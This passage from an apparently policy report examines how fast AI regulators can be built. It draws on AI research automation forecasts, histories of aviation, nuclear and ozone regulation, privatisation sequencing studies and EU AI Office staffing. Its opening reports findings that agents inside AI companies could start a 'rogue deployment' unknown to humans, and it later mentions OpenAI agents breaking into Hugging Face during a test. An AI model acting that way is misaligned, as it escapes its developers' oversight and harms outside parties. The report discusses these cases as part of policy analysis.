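Other risks don't require anyone outside the company to have access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

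AI developers face few of the usual obstacles to adoption when they use their own models internally. They have no customers to persuade, they often need no outside approval, and their staff already know how to use the models. This helps explain why internal use can grow by more than half in a month.

### When will AI research be automated?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group now forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)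 said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their forecasts considerably. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives one reason for the change. A new model had impressed him enough to cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need, meaning the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time, from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged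 that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would be enough.

Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives. Still, the November revision relies heavily on METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, which METR says could be 1.3-fold or threefold, and on evidence the public can't examine.

Other people read the same report differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, and against plans that work only if they come later. At one extreme, he reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. At the other is Narayanan's "over decades", but he is forecasting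 AI's effects on society. Even if research were largely automated in 2027, most hospitals could still work much as they do now in 2035.

The forecasters disagree mainly about AI's judgement. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. If progress depends on such ideas, faster coding and testing will help only up to a point. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. It also sees signs that AI's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic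 picked moments when the human did badly, and used another copy of Claude as the judge, the result shows a trend between models but not that they beat people. METR's finding that no AI-designed test was any use counts against Anthropic's view.

### Which pace governs which harm

A government doesn't have to settle that argument before it regulates everything, because the harms run on different clocks.

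Job losses mostly follow adoption. An employer has to buy a system and reorganise the work before it can cut jobs, so a labour ministry will usually see the change spread from firm to firm and can adjust unemployment insurance or retraining in response. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits this case well. The risk is that office software spreads faster than electric motors did. Revenue that grows eightfold in a year is a reason not to count on having decades to adjust.

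The risk of cyber misuse depends mainly on when capable models are released, because criminals can use them whether 5% or 50% of firms have adopted them. Safeguards therefore have to be in place on the day of release, and new models come out every few weeks. Even that can be too late, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

The risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot stop them, may depend on internal deployment. The systems most likely to cause it would be the newest ones, working on AI research with broad access to the company's computers, perhaps months before customers could use them. A law that applies only when a company puts a model on the market would not cover this internal use. To act in time, a regulator would need access to the company's internal tests and usage records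 before the model was released.

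## How long did it take to build regulators for earlier technologies?

The inspection office's four-year lead time and the 60-month window were both hypothetical, but older technologies provide real figures. Governments eventually brought aviation, nuclear energy and ozone-destroying chemicals under some control, and people designing an AI regulator often look to these cases for a model. Four milestones help show how long each stage took: the legal mandate, the first expert staff, the first binding act and the first enforcement.

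### Aviation

Congress regulated commercial flying about twelve years after it began in the United States. Historians are unsure of the exact start. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Pioneering Years* mentions a pilot who carried passengers between San Francisco and Oakland in 1913. Provenzo's *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (1979) describes the usual choice, an airline that ran for three months from 1 January 1914. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Congress acted largely because aviation companies asked it to, as they thought flying would never reach its commercial potential without federal rules.

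The first rules came seven months after the Act. William MacCracken, a lawyer and former flight instructor who had helped to write the Act, took charge of the new Aeronautics Branch in August. According to *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Branch's successor, he hired a test pilot as his first inspector on 6 December. The inspector examined his first aircraft the next day, before there were any rules to apply. MacCracken issued the rules on 31 December. He had drafted them in meetings with the industry, which wanted them, and he could rely on older bodies such as the Bureau of Lighthouses, which took on marking air routes.

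Applying the rules was slower. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes a grace period that let pilots and owners who had applied for licences on time carry on as before until July 1927. *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015) reports that by the end of 1927 the Branch had licensed 1,572 pilots, but 2,573 more were waiting. The Branch had hired only 15 inspectors in its first fiscal year, and they had to test pilots, examine aircraft, investigate accidents and catch offenders.

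Enforcement could not begin before 22 March 1927, and it was weak at first. According to an FAA history of Elmer Kintz, the Branch's first lawyer, he largely ignored violations for two years on MacCracken's instructions. In fiscal 1928, 54% of violators received no penalty. The normal fine was $25, and most fines went to drunk pilots. The Branch had no enforcement section until late 1928, and the section began with a staff of three: Kintz, an assistant and a clerk.

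The industry was still young. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929, if the figures in Century of Flight's *history of commercial aviation 1920*, a popular account, are right. The twelve years before the Act were by far the longest step, because so few people flew that Congress had little reason to hurry.

Thirty years later the government had to rebuild the system for a much larger industry. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which left them to spot other aircraft. The United States had already had 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, according to the official chronology by the FAA (2022), which also notes that air traffic had more than doubled since the war while the government had done little to expand traffic control. Reformers had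 wanted a new law since the early 1950s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*.

Four months before the collision, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the problem. Curtis warned in May 1957 of "a crisis in the making" and recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress created a temporary board that August. Two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower asked for a permanent agency on 13 June and signed the Federal Aviation Act ten weeks later. The Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, opened on 31 December 1958.

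It took two and a half years to get from the Grand Canyon collision to a working agency, and only the last four months came after the law passed. Most of that time was spent deciding who should control the airspace. In December 1957, for example, the existing civil aviation agency declared all airspace above 24,000 feet a control area, but it could not make pilots there follow its controllers in good weather, because that needed a rule change by a separate board. The FAA could open so soon after the Act because it inherited an organisation that already ran control towers and licensed pilots. An FAA history of its early years records that by 1961 the agency had 40,000 employees and American scheduled airlines were carrying 60 million passengers a year.

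The FAA was already operating when two airliners collided over New York in December 1960, killing 136 people, including eight on the ground. The agency began requiring pilots flying on instruments to report failures of their navigation or radio equipment only after the collision.

Flight recorders took longer still. Regulators first required a simple recorder on some airliners in 1941, but wartime shortages made the devices impossible to maintain and the rule lapsed in 1944. They tried again in 1947, found that nobody made a reliable recorder, and withdrew the rule one day before it was due to take effect. The third rule, in August 1957, lasted, but it came sixteen years after the first, mostly because the equipment had not existed. A law that requires AI developers to run safety tests could face the same delay if nobody has yet built a test that works.

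### Nuclear energy

The United States regulated nuclear energy at home almost at once. The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the following January a civilian commission took over the wartime bomb project, including its laboratories and experts. The government owned the technology, so the commission had no private industry to regulate.

In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violators without any government having a veto. The United States wanted inspections working before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan was effectively dead by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

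Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in December 1953, for an agency that would share civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957 with a mandate and was soon hiring experts, but governments let it check very little. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The IAEA's model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding by his count, and depended on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970.

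Winning governments' consent to inspection was therefore the slow part. It took about 25 years from Baruch's proposal. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, though fewer than a hundred power reactors were running worldwide in 1970. Even then, inspectors mostly checked what governments chose to declare. Iraq had accepted full safeguards but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In July 1991, when more than 400 power reactors were operating worldwide, the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its obligations, its first such finding against any country.

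### The ozone layer

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930, and later in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. An international committee of experts started work in 1977, eight years before the first treaty. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

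The treaty came slowly because the evidence kept changing and because countries with large CFC industries resisted limits. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%. So the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to do research and share information, but not to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which none of the standard models had predicted.

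The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol took effect in January 1989, and its members tightened it to a complete phase-out within two years. The first hard enforcement case came in December 1995, when Russia was about to miss the phase-out deadline and the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals over its objections.

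By the late 1980s the world was making roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year, so the technology was already entrenched when limits took effect. The limits still worked because a few large chemical companies made most of the supply and could develop substitutes, and most households hardly noticed which chemical a new refrigerator used.

| | US aviation | International nuclear safeguards | Ozone treaties |
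|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1913 or 1914 | 1956, first large power station | About 1930 |
| Legal mandate | May 1926 | July 1957 | March 1985, without limits |
| First expert staff | December 1926 | 1957–58 | 1977, as an advisory committee |
| First binding act | December 1926 | About 1960 for small reactors; early 1970s for all material | January 1989 |
| First enforcement | 1927–28 | 1991 | 1995 |
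| Mandate to enforcement | 1 to 2 years | 34 years | 10 years |
| Spread at that point | Under 200,000 airline passengers a year | Over 400 power reactors | Richer countries had almost phased CFCs out |

The last milestone is a poor measure of the ozone regime, because most countries had already complied without a contested case. It is more informative for the nuclear regime, which went a long time without such a case partly because inspectors could see so little. Hiring the first experts did not cause the delays in any of these examples.

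### How long ordinary rules take

Even an agency that already exists can take years to write a rule. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They deal with hazards such as asbestos, cranes and unguarded machinery. A standard took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years. Going by GAO's timelines, OSHA finished just over a third of the standards in less than five years.

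Part of the delay comes from the law. OSHA has to show that each standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. Its staff visit workplaces to check this, but usually only when the employer agrees. Surveying an industry requires White House approval, which takes at least a year. Consulting small businesses adds about eight months when the law requires it. Courts also require stronger evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, and the replacement took seven years.

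Politics accounts for more of the delay. OSHA's political heads stay for about three years and tend to bring new priorities, so work on a standard may stop and start. Some delays have no known cause. A GAO official told Safety+Health magazine, in *A delayed process*, that nobody had documented why the scaffolding standard took 19 years.

OSHA sometimes wrote rules quickly, with mixed results. It took 15 months to write a rule that set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants, but a court struck the rule down because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance. It later assigned nearly 50 of its standards staff, instead of the usual five, to a rule about strain injuries and finished within a year of proposing it, but Congress cancelled the rule. GAO lists both standards as wholly invalidated. These two cases suggest that speed was the reason but don't prove it,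 and a 1988 standard on the sterilising gas ethylene oxide took under two years and was not wholly invalidated.

Deadlines appear to shorten the process. The nine standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable took an average of 55 months, while the average for the other 49 works out at about 100. The timetables can't explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

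OSHA is slow compared with other US agencies. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA takes about 50% longer to issue rules than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. Those ratios would imply around 62 months for the EPA and 46 or less for the Transportation Department.

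At these rates, the overlapping plan in the simultaneity example would miss the 60-month window. The plan allowed 24 months for a law and then 12 for the standards, or 36 in total. At OSHA's average pace, the standards alone would take 93 months, and the government would finish after 117. With a timetable, it would finish after 79. Even if the standards took only 46 months, the total would be 70.

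MacCracken took seven months to produce his rules, but that was two decades before the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which generally requires federal agencies to publish proposals and invite comments. Most of the further requirements that slow OSHA down date from 1980 or later. An American AI agency could match his pace only if Congress excused it from some of these requirements. When Congress created OSHA, it similarly let the agency adopt existing industry standards for two years without the usual procedure. OSHA got a rulebook quickly, but four decades later it had never updated the vast majority of those standards.

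### The failures that history leaves out

GAO's average covers only standards that OSHA finished, and it would have been longer if it had included unfinished ones. For example, OSHA began work in 1997 on a limit for silica dust, which scars the lungs. It was still working on the limit when GAO reported in 2012, and did not issue it until 2016.

The same bias affects the choice of historical cases more severely. People remember the FAA, the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol because they exist and broadly work. The Baruch Plan has no lead time because nobody ever built the authority it described. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975 and still has no inspectors. Governments negotiated over inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Belfield notes that the American drug industry had lobbied against inspections for fear of losing trade secrets. On climate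 change, governments followed the ozone pattern with a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding limits in 1997. The United States never joined the protocol, Canada left it, and emissions kept rising.

A fair study would take every technology for which someone seriously proposed a regulator and count how many had a working one ten or twenty years later. Until someone does that study, the three successes are better treated as evidence of how fast regulators can be built when political conditions eventually become favorable. They are little evidence of how often that happens. Even the successes are disputed. Belfield calls the IAEA remarkably successful, while a critic he cites thinks the model has already failed.

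Using a regulator's founding date can also make the lead time look too short. Nuclear safeguards took under four years if we count from Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the founding of the IAEA in 1957, but closer to eighteen if we count to the start of comprehensive inspections.

### What carries over to AI

Each of these regulators controlled something physical that relatively few organisations could make. Belfield argues that frontier AI still has this feature, because training a model takes huge numbers of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear export lists each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. If he is right, a government could inspect large training runs somewhat as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants. He concedes that his argument weakens if developers can get the same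 results with less computing power or spread training over many sites.

The comparison with uranium and CFCs no longer holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, because copies of the weights stay in use, while uranium runs out and a CFC factory can close.

An AI regulator should be able to handle the number of products. The FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr* shows that the Aeronautics Branch had approved 9 aircraft designs by June 1927 and 170 by June 1929, 123 of them in the final twelve months. METR's log of new AI models implies about 21 a year. One approval can cover every copy of a model, as one certificate covers every aircraft built to a design. But while engineers in the 1920s knew roughly what made a wing fail, nobody has an equally dependable way to tell whether an AI model is safe, and developers may keep changing a model or connecting it to new tools after testing.

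How much an AI regulator would resemble OSHA depends on what it oversees. American mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and officials told GAO that this helped them keep up with a single, fairly uniform industry. An office that supervised a handful of frontier developers could work the same way. One responsible for AI in hospitals, banks and schools would be closer to OSHA, because it would oversee a vast range of workplaces and could visit only a small share of them.

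Mistrust between rival powers is an obstacle to international control of AI, as it was to control of nuclear weapons in 1946. The Soviet Union's objections to inspectors on its territory blocked arms control agreements for years, and the first agreements relied on satellites and other means that needed no cooperation. Belfield expects mistrust between the United States and China to make an inspection agency of American allies more likely than one that includes both countries. He also accepts that building his proposed institutions could take years or decades.

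Earlier regulators also had more notice. The prototype of America's first jet airliner, the Boeing 707, flew in July 1954, and the 707 entered service in October 1958. Officials had more than four years to prepare and still barely kept up, with the FAA opening two months after the first jet service. Frontier developers now finish new models every few months, and may use them internally before any official knows they exist.

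## Do outcomes improve when the regulator comes before the market?

To find out whether order matters, researchers need to compare many places that introduced the same market and the same kind of regulator in different orders. The FAA's history alone can't show whether opening the agency two years earlier would have made flying safer. The best examples for comparison come from the 1980s and 1990s, when dozens of governments sold their telephone and electricity companies to private owners or lifted controls on their banks. Some set up a regulator first, some did so afterwards, and some never did.

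### Telephones and power stations

In *Of Carts and Horses* (2003), the economist Scott Wallsten found that countries had more telecoms investment and more telephones per person after selling the national phone company if they had set up a regulator first. Investors also paid more for the phone companies in those countries. Wallsten was testing the assumption that market institutions would develop once firms had private owners. Many Western advisers made that assumption in the early 1990s when they urged Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to privatise quickly, as he recounts in *Does sequencing matter?*

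Investors paid less for monopolies when no regulator was in place, though they might have been expected to pay more. This suggests they feared an unpredictable government more than a regulator with known rules. But they may have paid more in countries that regulated early simply because those countries were safer places to invest.

Wallsten's data covered 197 countries from 1985 to 1999, according to Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004). Their paper, *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*, ran a similar test on 25 developing countries that had privatised at least some power generation by 2001. It compared each country with itself over time, allowing for changes in income, urbanisation, industry and economic freedom. Countries that had a regulator before they privatised went on to generate about 6% more electricity per person than the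 other reforms and conditions would predict, and had about 4.5% more generating capacity. Introducing competition before privatisation was associated with gains of similar size, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Privatisation, competition and regulation had no detectable effect individually.

These results rest on very few countries. By the dates Zhang and colleagues list, only eight of the 25 clearly created the regulator in an earlier year than the sale: South Africa and seven Latin American countries. Anything else that improved Latin American electricity in the 1990s could therefore look like a benefit of regulating first. Countries that introduced competition early also tended to regulate early, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Zhang and colleagues also counted a regulator as independent if no ministry directly controlled it, whatever powers it had. When they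 later studied 36 countries, competition seemed to help by itself, while regulation and privatisation still did not.

In the eight countries, the regulator's head start ranged from one to six years. An agency that opened the year before the sale counted as having come first, so a government can't use these results to work out how long a head start it needs. The results also provide little evidence about overlapping the steps, because only Georgia and Panama made all three changes in a single year. Some tentative evidence comes from telecoms, where a World Bank study that Zhang and colleagues cite found more phone lines in countries that introduced competition and privatisation together than in those that privatised first.

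One reason it can be hard to catch up later is that governments sometimes promised buyers a monopoly for a number of years to make sure the sale succeeded. They could not then introduce competition without breaking a contract. Wallsten (1999), in *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets*, studied 30 African and Latin American countries and warned that even temporary monopolies may delay better service.

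### Banks

More phone lines and more electricity are benefits, but most arguments for regulating AI early are about preventing harm, so banking is a closer comparison. Many governments used to cap the interest rates banks could charge, which made risky loans unprofitable. Lifting the caps let banks finance riskier projects, including some good ones, but bank staff had little practice judging such loans and regulators had little practice monitoring them.

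Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998), in *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, examined 53 countries between 1980 and 1995. They estimated how the chance of a banking crisis changed once a country began to free its interest rates, allowing for growth, inflation and other economic conditions. Crises were more likely after liberalisation, especially where the state enforced its laws badly. Their estimates imply that liberalisation multiplied the odds of a crisis by nearly six in a country with the lowest score for law and order. The odds rose by about three-quarters in a country with a middling score and fell in one with the top score.

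The danger took time to appear. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no significant increase in crises in the first three years after liberalisation. A government that liberalised its banks could have gone three years without a crisis and concluded that its supervisors were good enough. The timing varies between countries. *Regulation, Financial Crises and Liberalization Traps* cites a count in which liberalisation preceded roughly 70% of banking crises, so many crises had some other origin.

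This evidence is about the strength of institutions and only indirectly about whether regulation should come before liberalisation. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache measured how well a country enforced its laws in general, but did not record when it set up a bank supervisor or how good its banking rules were. National income also predicted which countries could liberalise safely, so their measures of law enforcement may partly reflect wealth. If wealth is what matters, a poor country would gain less from hiring supervisors first than the figures imply. They recommend gradual liberalisation, because even a government that wants strong institutions cannot create them quickly.

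Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's results also offer an argument against waiting. Countries whose old controls had held interest rates below inflation, so that savings lost value, had more developed financial systems after liberalising, even if they had a crisis. They put the gain at 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points of economic growth a year. Where the old controls had been milder, a crisis roughly cancelled the benefit. They call these figures tentative, and five-year averages cover a rather short period for judging growth.

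### Owners who could block the rules

The first owners in a new market might prevent later regulation, and averages across countries do not show how. Russia is the best-known example. Between 1992 and 1994 the government privatized thousands of state firms, partly by giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. Russia had no courts or regulators that could protect small shareholders. From 1995 the government let a few well-connected banks acquire large stakes in some of its most valuable oil and metals companies for much less than the stakes were worth.

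The law scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova had hoped that rapid privatisation would revive Russia's economy, but in 2000 they published an account of what went wrong. Managers and controlling shareholders had stripped money out of the companies they ran, and the new owners of the largest ones used their wealth to corrupt the government further and to block reforms that might have restrained them. These owners were early winners in Hellman's sense, rather than the angry voters Elster had feared. The three scholars also blamed punitive taxes, organised crime and an obstructive bureaucracy, so the order of reforms was only part of the problem.

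Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, defended quick privatisation on the grounds that it would reduce the state's power and make a return to communism less likely. On this view, a government that waited for good courts might lose office before it had them, and its successors might cancel the programme. The fear was reasonable, since the Communist candidate reached the second round of Russia's presidential election in 1996. Black and his co-authors also accepted that managers would have kept stealing from the firms if the state had waited to sell them, though perhaps less.

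Whether Russia needed to privatize so quickly in the 1990s cannot be tested, but the case for speed is stronger for the vouchers than for the later deals. The vouchers spread shares among many owners, most of them weak. The later deals sold the largest companies to a handful of banks, creating a few owners with enough money to defeat a regulator. Keeping the Communists out of power did not obviously require such low prices.

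### Why early regulators may look better than they were

The countries in the sequencing studies were not randomly assigned to set up a regulator before or after a sale. A government that manages to set one up first probably has better officials, more patience and less need for quick cash than one that doesn't. Any of these could improve its phone service without the regulator's help. This confounding is the main reason to distrust the studies.

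Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2008), in *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries*, used data on 86 countries from 1985 to 1999 and found that those with riskier institutions and tighter budgets were less likely to create a separate telecoms regulator. Growth of the phone network also helped to predict whether a country would create one, so cause and effect may run in both directions. When they allowed for this, having a separate regulator had either no significant effect on the fixed-line network or a negative one. They tested whether a regulator existed, not whether it came before privatisation, so Wallsten could still be right about order. But their result makes it harder to attribute all the good outcomes in the countries he studied that regulated early to the regulator.

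Zhang and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, so a difference that never changed, such as Chile always having better courts than Gabon, would not affect the results. This method can't separate the effects of changes that happen together, as when a new government creates a regulator, steadies the currency and seeks foreign investors within a year or two. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments sell their worst power companies quickly and their good ones more slowly. The regulated companies would then look better even if the regulator had done nothing.

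The bias can also run the other way. Gupta, Ham and Svejnar found that the Czech government privatised its more profitable firms first, so early sales there would look successful whatever the rules were. Gasmi and Recuero Virto cite research on 37 countries, which found that those with weak investor protection were more likely to create an independent regulator. That would make regulators look worse than they were.

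Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, tried to get around the problem in 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They used political, institutional and economic conditions to predict which order of reform a country would choose, then related the predicted order to how its telecoms performed. They found that having a regulator before privatisation improved access to telephones but raised the price of fixed lines. The method works only if the conditions used for the prediction affect telecoms solely through the order of reform. This is a strong assumption, because a country's institutions could affect telecoms in other ways. The higher prices aren't necessarily a failure, since state monopolies often sold lines below cost, but they may have left customers who already had a line worse off.

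Regulating first seems more likely than not to have helped in telephones and electricity, because researchers using different methods found a benefit in both industries. How much it helped is far less certain.

### Nobody schedules AI

A government that owns the telephone company can delay its sale until a regulator is ready, though phone service will remain as poor as before in the meantime. AI developers already own their models and decide when to release them. To put the regulator first, a government would need the power to delay a release and staff able to decide when to use that power, which is most of the regulatory capacity it is trying to build. For systems already on sale, it is too late to put the regulator first.

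The evidence applies more directly to uses of AI that the state controls. A government decides whether its benefits offices will let software judge claims, whether public hospitals will buy a diagnostic system and whether driverless taxis may use the roads. It can delay each of these until someone can check the results, much as it could have delayed selling a power station.

Wallsten's finding on investment probably doesn't carry over to AI, so it is weak evidence against companies' claim that early regulation will drive investors away. Investors in telephone and power companies had to put money into cables and power stations that they could not move, and they worried that politicians would later hold down prices or interfere in other ways. A regulator partly relieved that worry. AI developers have attracted plenty of money without that reassurance, so there is little reason to expect a new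 regulator to bring them more. The telephone and electricity studies also did not measure accidents or misuse.

The political lesson from Russia probably carries over best to AI. It would be weaker, though, because most of the governments likely to regulate AI companies have stronger courts and a freer press than Russia had. The argument for speed also has a parallel in AI, since established professions and firms could use a long wait for a regulator to keep out AI services that would compete with them.

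How much people lose by waiting also depends on how badly they are served now. Countries whose savers had been losing money every year gained from lifting controls on their banks, even when a crisis followed. A region with hardly any doctors might similarly gain from a medical AI that sometimes fails. But those countries could recover from a banking crisis, so their experience is no guide to irreversible harms.

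## How quickly has the capacity to oversee AI been built since 2023?

Since 2023, governments have mostly gained either experts who can assess AI models or legal power over the companies that build them, but not both. The United Kingdom hired experts within months but gave them no powers over companies. The European Union passed a law with strong powers, but this took years, and it has struggled to hire people to apply the law. The four milestones from the older cases (legal mandate, first expert staff, first binding act and first enforcement) show how far each government has got.

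### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for, and the final Act still mostly does. The Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or screens loan applicants as examples of high-risk systems, and social scoring as a banned practice.

This approach suits a tool with one job. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months after the proposal, could attempt all of these jobs and many others. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that build general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that those companies should regulate themselves. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, and developers of the most capable models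 must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than 39 months after the proposal. The delay had one advantage, because if the EU had passed the original text before ChatGPT appeared, the law would have contained almost nothing about the models that now worry officials most.

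Even then, nobody could enforce most of the Act. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August, but the Commission could not investigate or fine a model developer until 2 August 2026. The code of practice explaining those duties was due by May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before they took effect. Most large developers signed it, though Meta did not.

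For a year, then, developers had duties that no regulator could punish them for ignoring. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers had to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models. The Office also held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their safety practices, and it still prefers to start with these talks.

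Before August 2026, the EU's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their models depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI approached the Commission itself, while Anthropic proved more difficult. The Office can now demand documents, request access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

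### Staffing the AI Office

In May 2024 the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported that the EU AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. A year later it had just over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it had 145.

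Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament in a written reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A Commission official gave Soares (2026) a slightly lower figure of 38 for the safety unit, and 34 for the unit for regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan (2026) counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By these counts, roughly 40 people or fewer check the world's most capable models on behalf of 27 countries.

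The total of 145 therefore overstates regulatory capacity. Four of the Office's six units do other work, such as supporting robotics research and AI in health care. An early opinion piece in European Business Review made this complaint, citing officials' December 2023 promise of 80 extra staff for the AI Act alone. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people combined. They had 72 in July 2026, by the official's figures. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

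Pay is one reason the Office has hired slowly. Transformer found it advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. But the British institute also pays far less than the companies and has hired faster, so pay can't be the only reason. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and officials also feel pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

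Senior posts took the longest to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who helps oversee model testing, closed in December 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported at the end of July 2026 that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post. A panel of 60 independent experts had also held its first meeting by then. The Office therefore had its main scientific advisers in place only shortly before its powers began.

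### The missing standards

The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and to allow human oversight, among other things. A company that sells software for sorting job applications needs to know how accurate the software must be and how to measure that. Technical standards are supposed to answer such questions. If a company follows an official European standard, regulators presume that it complies with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

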